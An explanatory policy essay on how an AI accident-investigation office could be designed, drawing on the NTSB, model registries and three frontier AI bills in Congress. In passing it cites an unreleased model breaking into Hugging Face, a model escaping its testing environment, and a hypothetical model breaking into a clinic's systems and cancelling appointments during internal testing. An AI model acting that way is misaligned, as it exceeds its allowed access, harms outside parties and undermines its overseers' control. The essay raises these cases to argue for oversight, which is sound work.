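### How the transportation board works

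The NTSB investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States, along with serious rail, pipeline and shipping accidents and some road crashes. A catch-all in its statute also lets the board investigate any other transportation accident if it decides that the accident is catastrophic or involves a recurring problem, or that an investigation would help it do its job.

Aircraft operators must report an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft suffers substantial damage. They must also immediately report certain incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, usually requires a report only after an injury.

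Investigators can inspect wreckage and subpoena records and witnesses. They usually invite the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to contribute expertise, but keep out lawyers and insurers. The board then states the probable cause and recommends changes. Only other agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can ground an aircraft or take away a pilot's license.

The board does not assign blame or liability, and Congress has barred people from using the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. An engineer who expects a report to determine who pays has a reason to say as little as possible. The protection is only partial, because lawyers can still use the investigators' factual findings and the FAA can bring its own case. RAND researchers who studied the board in the late 1990s warned that manufacturers helping an investigation may still protect themselves when large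 lawsuits are likely.

The NTSB has already investigated a fatal AI failure. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The board found that the immediate cause was the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, but it also criticized Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests. The board could investigate without an AI statute because the failure was a road crash, and it did not matter that the car was not yet on sale.

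### How often people follow its advice

The NTSB has issued over 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. That is a good record for a body that cannot compel anyone to adopt them. But the board itself decides which responses are acceptable, and the figure gives equal weight to minor and major changes, such as a new paragraph in a training manual and a new braking system.

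Expensive recommendations can stall for decades. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board began calling for equipment that automatically stops a train before a collision. Congress required it only in 2008, after a crash in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing it in 2020. By the board's count, the equipment could have prevented more than 150 accidents, in which about 300 people died.

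Recommendations can also stall because nobody answers them. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, but private companies have no such duty. In 2017 the board asked six carmakers to restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five replied, but in February 2020 the board's chairman said that Tesla had still not formally answered after 881 days.

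### Proposals for AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. It would have reviewed plans for important systems, monitored the systems in use and investigated their failures.

The US government came closest to this with the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 to study major computer intrusions. In 2024 the board published a detailed account of how Microsoft's avoidable errors had let hackers read American officials' email. But it had no subpoena power and no statute of its own. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An investigator that may embarrass powerful people needs a legal basis that the executive cannot quickly remove.

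An AI board would also find it harder to know when to investigate. Everyone notices a plane crash, but 3,000 people who each receive one wrong letter may never learn about the others. The board would need to look for patterns in complaints and hear about near misses. In aviation, pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. California gave OpenAI no such reason to disclose its break-in, and the attorney general later sued the company.

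### Registering models

Investigators cannot examine a system they have never heard of. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the United States requires the registration of cars, pesticides and medical devices but had no registration system specifically for AI. China registers algorithms and chatbots.

In 2023, she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of AI models. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country. They would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and what they knew about the risks. They would not have to pass any test to register. The registry would start with models just larger than any then available, because it was meant to cover models that officials did not yet understand, whether or not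 anyone had shown them to be dangerous.

Commercial buyers would face penalties if they used a model without checking its registration, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work. Developers, including those based abroad, would then have a commercial reason to register. The government could also quickly stop businesses from using a model by suspending its registration. Because the registry would let the government restrict models as well as monitor them, lawmakers would have to decide who may suspend a registration and on what evidence.

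The proposal has a gap of the kind it was designed to close, because it applies to developers who want to deploy a model, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Hadfield treats purely internal deployment as an open question, at least for a business that downloads a model for its own use. A registry meant to help investigators would need to list a model from the start of a large training run.

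Other proposals differ in how far they go beyond monitoring. A 2023 framework from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal combined registration with licensing, audits and duties to test models and report incidents. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is closer to monitoring alone. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, to track how well AI systems can develop their own successors.

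### Three supporting clauses

An office with the power to examine may find a harm that no office can stop, so a mandate also needs a way to add to the list of things an office can act on. Britain's power to bring chatbots under Ofcom has no deadline, and ministers took over seven months to begin consulting on its use. American drug law lets the attorney general act faster, by placing a new drug in the most restricted category for two years to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety while officials study whether to keep it there. A temporary listing for AI could work the same way and lapse unless the legislature confirmed it.

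Deadlines often fail when nothing happens to an official who misses one. In 2008 Congress told the Department of Transportation to write a rule to help drivers see behind their cars, with a final version due in February 2011. The department issued it in March 2014. A drafter can instead specify a default, such as a temporary listing that takes effect automatically if the minister does nothing. That makes delay harder, but a busy minister could then restrict a harmless product by accident.

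The second clause is a referral duty, which requires a body to pass a case outside its mandate to another body and track the outcome. Dutch administrative law has a simple version. An authority that receives a letter clearly meant for another authority must forward it and tell the sender. If there is no other authority to forward it to, it returns the letter to the sender. This works well for a complaint sent to the wrong office, but it doesn't help the victim of a harm that no authority covers.

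A referral duty therefore needs a default owner, a named body that must keep the case if nobody else takes it. The EU's Digital Services Act does this on a small scale. Each member country appoints a coordinator to supervise everything under that law that the country has not assigned to someone else. The danger is that other offices will send the default owner every difficult, expensive or unpopular case. The law can discourage this by giving the receiving office a deadline to refuse and by publishing how many cases each office sends away. The law should also require the complainant's consent to a referral, since it may pass on medical or immigration records.

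The third clause requires each office to publish how many cases it refused for lack of jurisdiction, by subject. If the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office had this duty, the 185 hypothetical complaints it turned away about misread permits would appear in a public table, and Congress could see that the problem was accuracy.

An office can get around this clause by recording a refusal under another heading, such as "insufficient evidence", so someone independent should check a sample of closed files each year. The figures would also leave out people who never complained, and an organized campaign could inflate the totals, so they are more useful for choosing what to investigate than for measuring how common a harm is.

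### What coordination achieves without new powers

Governments often try coordination first because it needs no legislation. Britain's competition, privacy and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020, and the financial regulator joined the following year. The forum has no legal powers of its own and cannot give its members orders.

It can still help with problems that several of them share. Its members have worked out joint positions where their rules can conflict, such as when better privacy for users might also protect a large company from competitors. In 2024 it began a pilot advice service that gave companies a single combined answer to a question that fell under at least two of the four regulators. A question that fell under none was ineligible, so the service helped where mandates overlapped but not with harms that none of the four covered.

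In the Grok case, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office both belonged to the forum, so they had an established way to share evidence and avoid duplicating work. But cooperation could not extend Ofcom's powers to the standalone Grok service. In 2021, a House of Lords committee recommended giving the forum a statutory basis and the power to settle conflicts between members, but those changes would not have expanded what Ofcom could regulate either.

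The forum could help identify gaps without any legislation by keeping a joint list of complaints that every member had refused. By comparing their refusals, the four regulators could tell much more easily than any complainant whether a harm had no owner.

### A first draft for an invented office

Suppose a country wants a National AI Office, and a cautious drafter produces this mandate:

1. The Office oversees AI systems used in hiring, lending and medical diagnosis.
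2. It may investigate such a system, once it is on sale or in public use, if the system may have caused unlawful discrimination, death or serious injury.
3. In an investigation, it may demand documents, order changes and fine the provider up to $10 million.
4. It must close any complaint outside clauses 1 and 2.

In the Office's first year, six things go wrong:

- A hiring program on sale to employers unlawfully marks down applicants over 50.
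- A government program wrongly stops 250 people's benefits every month, at the same rate in every group.
- A companion chatbot encourages lonely people to rely on it, and 40 families report that a relative has become depressed and stopped seeing friends.
- A tax assistant makes the same mistake on 500,000 returns, costing each person $40, or $20 million in total.
- An unreleased model breaks into a clinic's booking system during an internal test and cancels 400 appointments.
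- A general chatbot gives slightly slanted answers about the parties in an election.

The Office can act only on the hiring program. It must close the other five cases.

### Revising it clause by clause

The drafter should first split clause 3 so that the Office can demand documents and inspect systems in any examination, but can order changes and impose fines only within the original limits of clauses 1 and 2. Widening the power to examine will then not expose thousands of companies to fines, though the split alone catches no new failures. Precision is still valuable where the Office can punish. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules are likely to work better the more precisely lawmakers identify a harm and who is best placed to prevent it.

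**Clause 1** now lets the Office examine AI in any use, but the mandate still covers none of the five cases because Clause 2 requires discrimination, death or serious injury. Several limits each exclude these cases, and the drafter has removed only one. A legislature could announce that its AI office now covers every sector without helping any of these people.

**Clause 2** needs two changes. First, instead of listing wrongs, it should let the Office examine a system that has harmed, or could seriously harm, people's health, liberty, income, property or access to public services. This brings in the benefits program and the chatbot. Second, it should add "individually or in total" after that list, which brings in the tax assistant.

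The drawback is mostly the volume of complaints. Suppose complaints within the mandate rise from 400 a year to 6,000, and each takes two hours to screen. Screening then takes 12,000 hours a year instead of 800, which is the work of seven or eight people. If a full examination takes one investigator a year, a team of 40 can examine about one complaint in 150. The Office will have to publish how it chooses which complaints to examine, and most complainants will still be turned down. The reason they are given will now be that the Office chose not to investigate. People can challenge that decision, and it could change if the Office had a bigger budget.

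The second change to clause 2 adds "at any stage, including training and internal testing", which brings the clinic's case under the mandate. For this to work, developers must register large training runs and report any case where a model enters an outsider's systems. The Office will then hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so it has to pay for serious security. Some developers may move their tests abroad.

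**New clause 5** copies the NTSB's rules. Nobody may use the Office's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, and the Office may not fine people on the basis of statements it compelled them to make. This should let engineers speak more freely. But the Office may learn of a serious violation and be unable to prove it by other means, and an injured person may read a report that explains what happened and be unable to use it in court. Victims should therefore keep access to the factual record, even though this will make companies more guarded.

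**New clause 6** requires anyone who receives a recommendation, whether a company or a government department, to reply publicly within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. This would have prevented Tesla's long silence, but it would not have stopped the railroads from taking so long to act.

**New clause 7** contains the amendment power. If the Office recommends adding a use or a kind of harm to those it can punish, the minister must decide within six months. A temporary listing lasts a year. If the minister does not decide in time, the listing takes effect.

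**Clause 4** becomes a referral duty. When a case falls outside its mandate, the Office must offer it to the right body, which has 20 working days to accept. If nobody accepts the case, the Office records it, tells the complainant and lists it in a quarterly table of refusals.

| Failure | First draft | Revised: may examine | Revised: may order or fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring program | Examine, order and fine | Yes | Yes |
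| Benefits program | Nothing | Yes | Only after a new listing |
| Companion chatbot | Nothing | Yes | Only after a new listing |
| Tax assistant | Nothing | Yes | Only after a new listing |
| Clinic break-in | Nothing | Yes | Only after a new listing |
| Election answers | Nothing | No, but the Office must refer or record it | No |

The drafter deliberately left elections out of clause 2. A government that influenced the Office could do damage even without the power to fine anyone, by using an inquiry to pressure a chatbot company a month before a vote. Referrals about elections go to the electoral commission. If the commission also lacks the power to act, the case appears in the table, and the legislature can decide whether to give that power to a more independent body.

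### Where the revised mandate is too slow

The benefits case shows the main weakness of letting the Office investigate but not order changes. Suppose the Office takes six months to investigate and report, the department uses its full 90 days and then refuses to change the program, and the minister takes another six months to list it. By then, fifteen months have passed and the program has wrongly stopped 3,750 people's benefits. Under the first draft the program might have continued indefinitely, but fifteen months is still too long for someone who could not pay the rent in the second month.

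The drafter could let the Office ask a judge for a 60-day halt when people face immediate and serious harm. If a judge granted one at the end of the second month, 500 people would already have lost their benefits. Some examinations would become legal disputes from the first day, a problem the NTSB has avoided. That drawback seems acceptable when a program is stopping people's income. The judge could also limit the order to automatic decisions and let staff keep processing claims by hand.

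In the chatbot case, by contrast, investigators might be unable to show that the app caused anyone's depression, even after interviewing the families and reading conversations that users had agreed to share. An order would then be hard to write and even harder to defend. A public report recommending that the company measure users' reliance on the app and publish the results may therefore be the right outcome for a first case.

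### The three bills in Congress

By December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who examines the models and what the government may order.

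| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Verification, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and a power to block release |
| Status | Revised bill | Introduced bill | Discussion draft |

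Most of the detail on FRONTIER comes from the July 2026 version, which its sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that version a "visibility bill at heart". Every developer of a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Larger developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The largest, roughly five companies, would need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

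The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California does, but defines critical safety incidents more broadly. Losing control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorized access to its weights. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, although it could have disputed whether this was a loss of control, because the text does not define the term.

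When the July bill came out, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited a model's escape from its developer's testing environment and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the bill would make information about them available mainly to officials. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Verifiers' assessments would be exempt from freedom of information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

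The July bill would let the new Under Secretary for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that "encompass" the models that present catastrophic risk, yet if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

The rules for verifiers are better because they account for technical change. An organization that wants a license must explain how its methods will keep pace with new technology, and it must lose the license if those methods become obsolete. Few mandates include a way to retire outdated methods of oversight.

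Critics of relying on visibility alone want oversight bodies to have enforcement power too. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes ARI (2026) argues that transparency will "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The railroads' delay supports this argument. A country can survive waiting decades for a recommendation to become law if each accident kills a few dozen people, but not if the first accident is the catastrophe the law is meant to prevent.

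MONITOR and SAFE AI both go further toward letting overseers give orders. Adam Schiff, MONITOR's sponsor, had earlier called for independent monitors inside AI companies who could evaluate and report risks (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). His bill adds a requirement that companies get a license before releasing a model. If the license is the main control, it may never apply to a research prototype that nobody plans to release. SAFE AI would catch more at that stage, because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight.

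Requirements like these work only if the evaluators have enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an earlier framework. CAISI would have had to test every model before release but could not have blocked one, and developers could have gone ahead if testing ran late. An understaffed evaluator would have let every model through. Under a licensing law, the same shortage could delay every model, including safe ones.

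The bills would do little for most of the victims in the invented office's six failures. The clinic break-in would probably trigger a report under FRONTIER's July text. The clinic might also have a claim for damages under SAFE AI, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But a program that stops people's benefits may be a small piece of software that no frontier law covers, and FRONTIER's catastrophic risks do not include lost income or loneliness. This narrow scope is reasonable for bills about the most dangerous models, but passing one of them would not give the country an office for AI failures in general.

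SAFE AI also has a timing problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out. If the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, the secretary could stop a dangerous model during that time but would have no inspectors on site to identify one.
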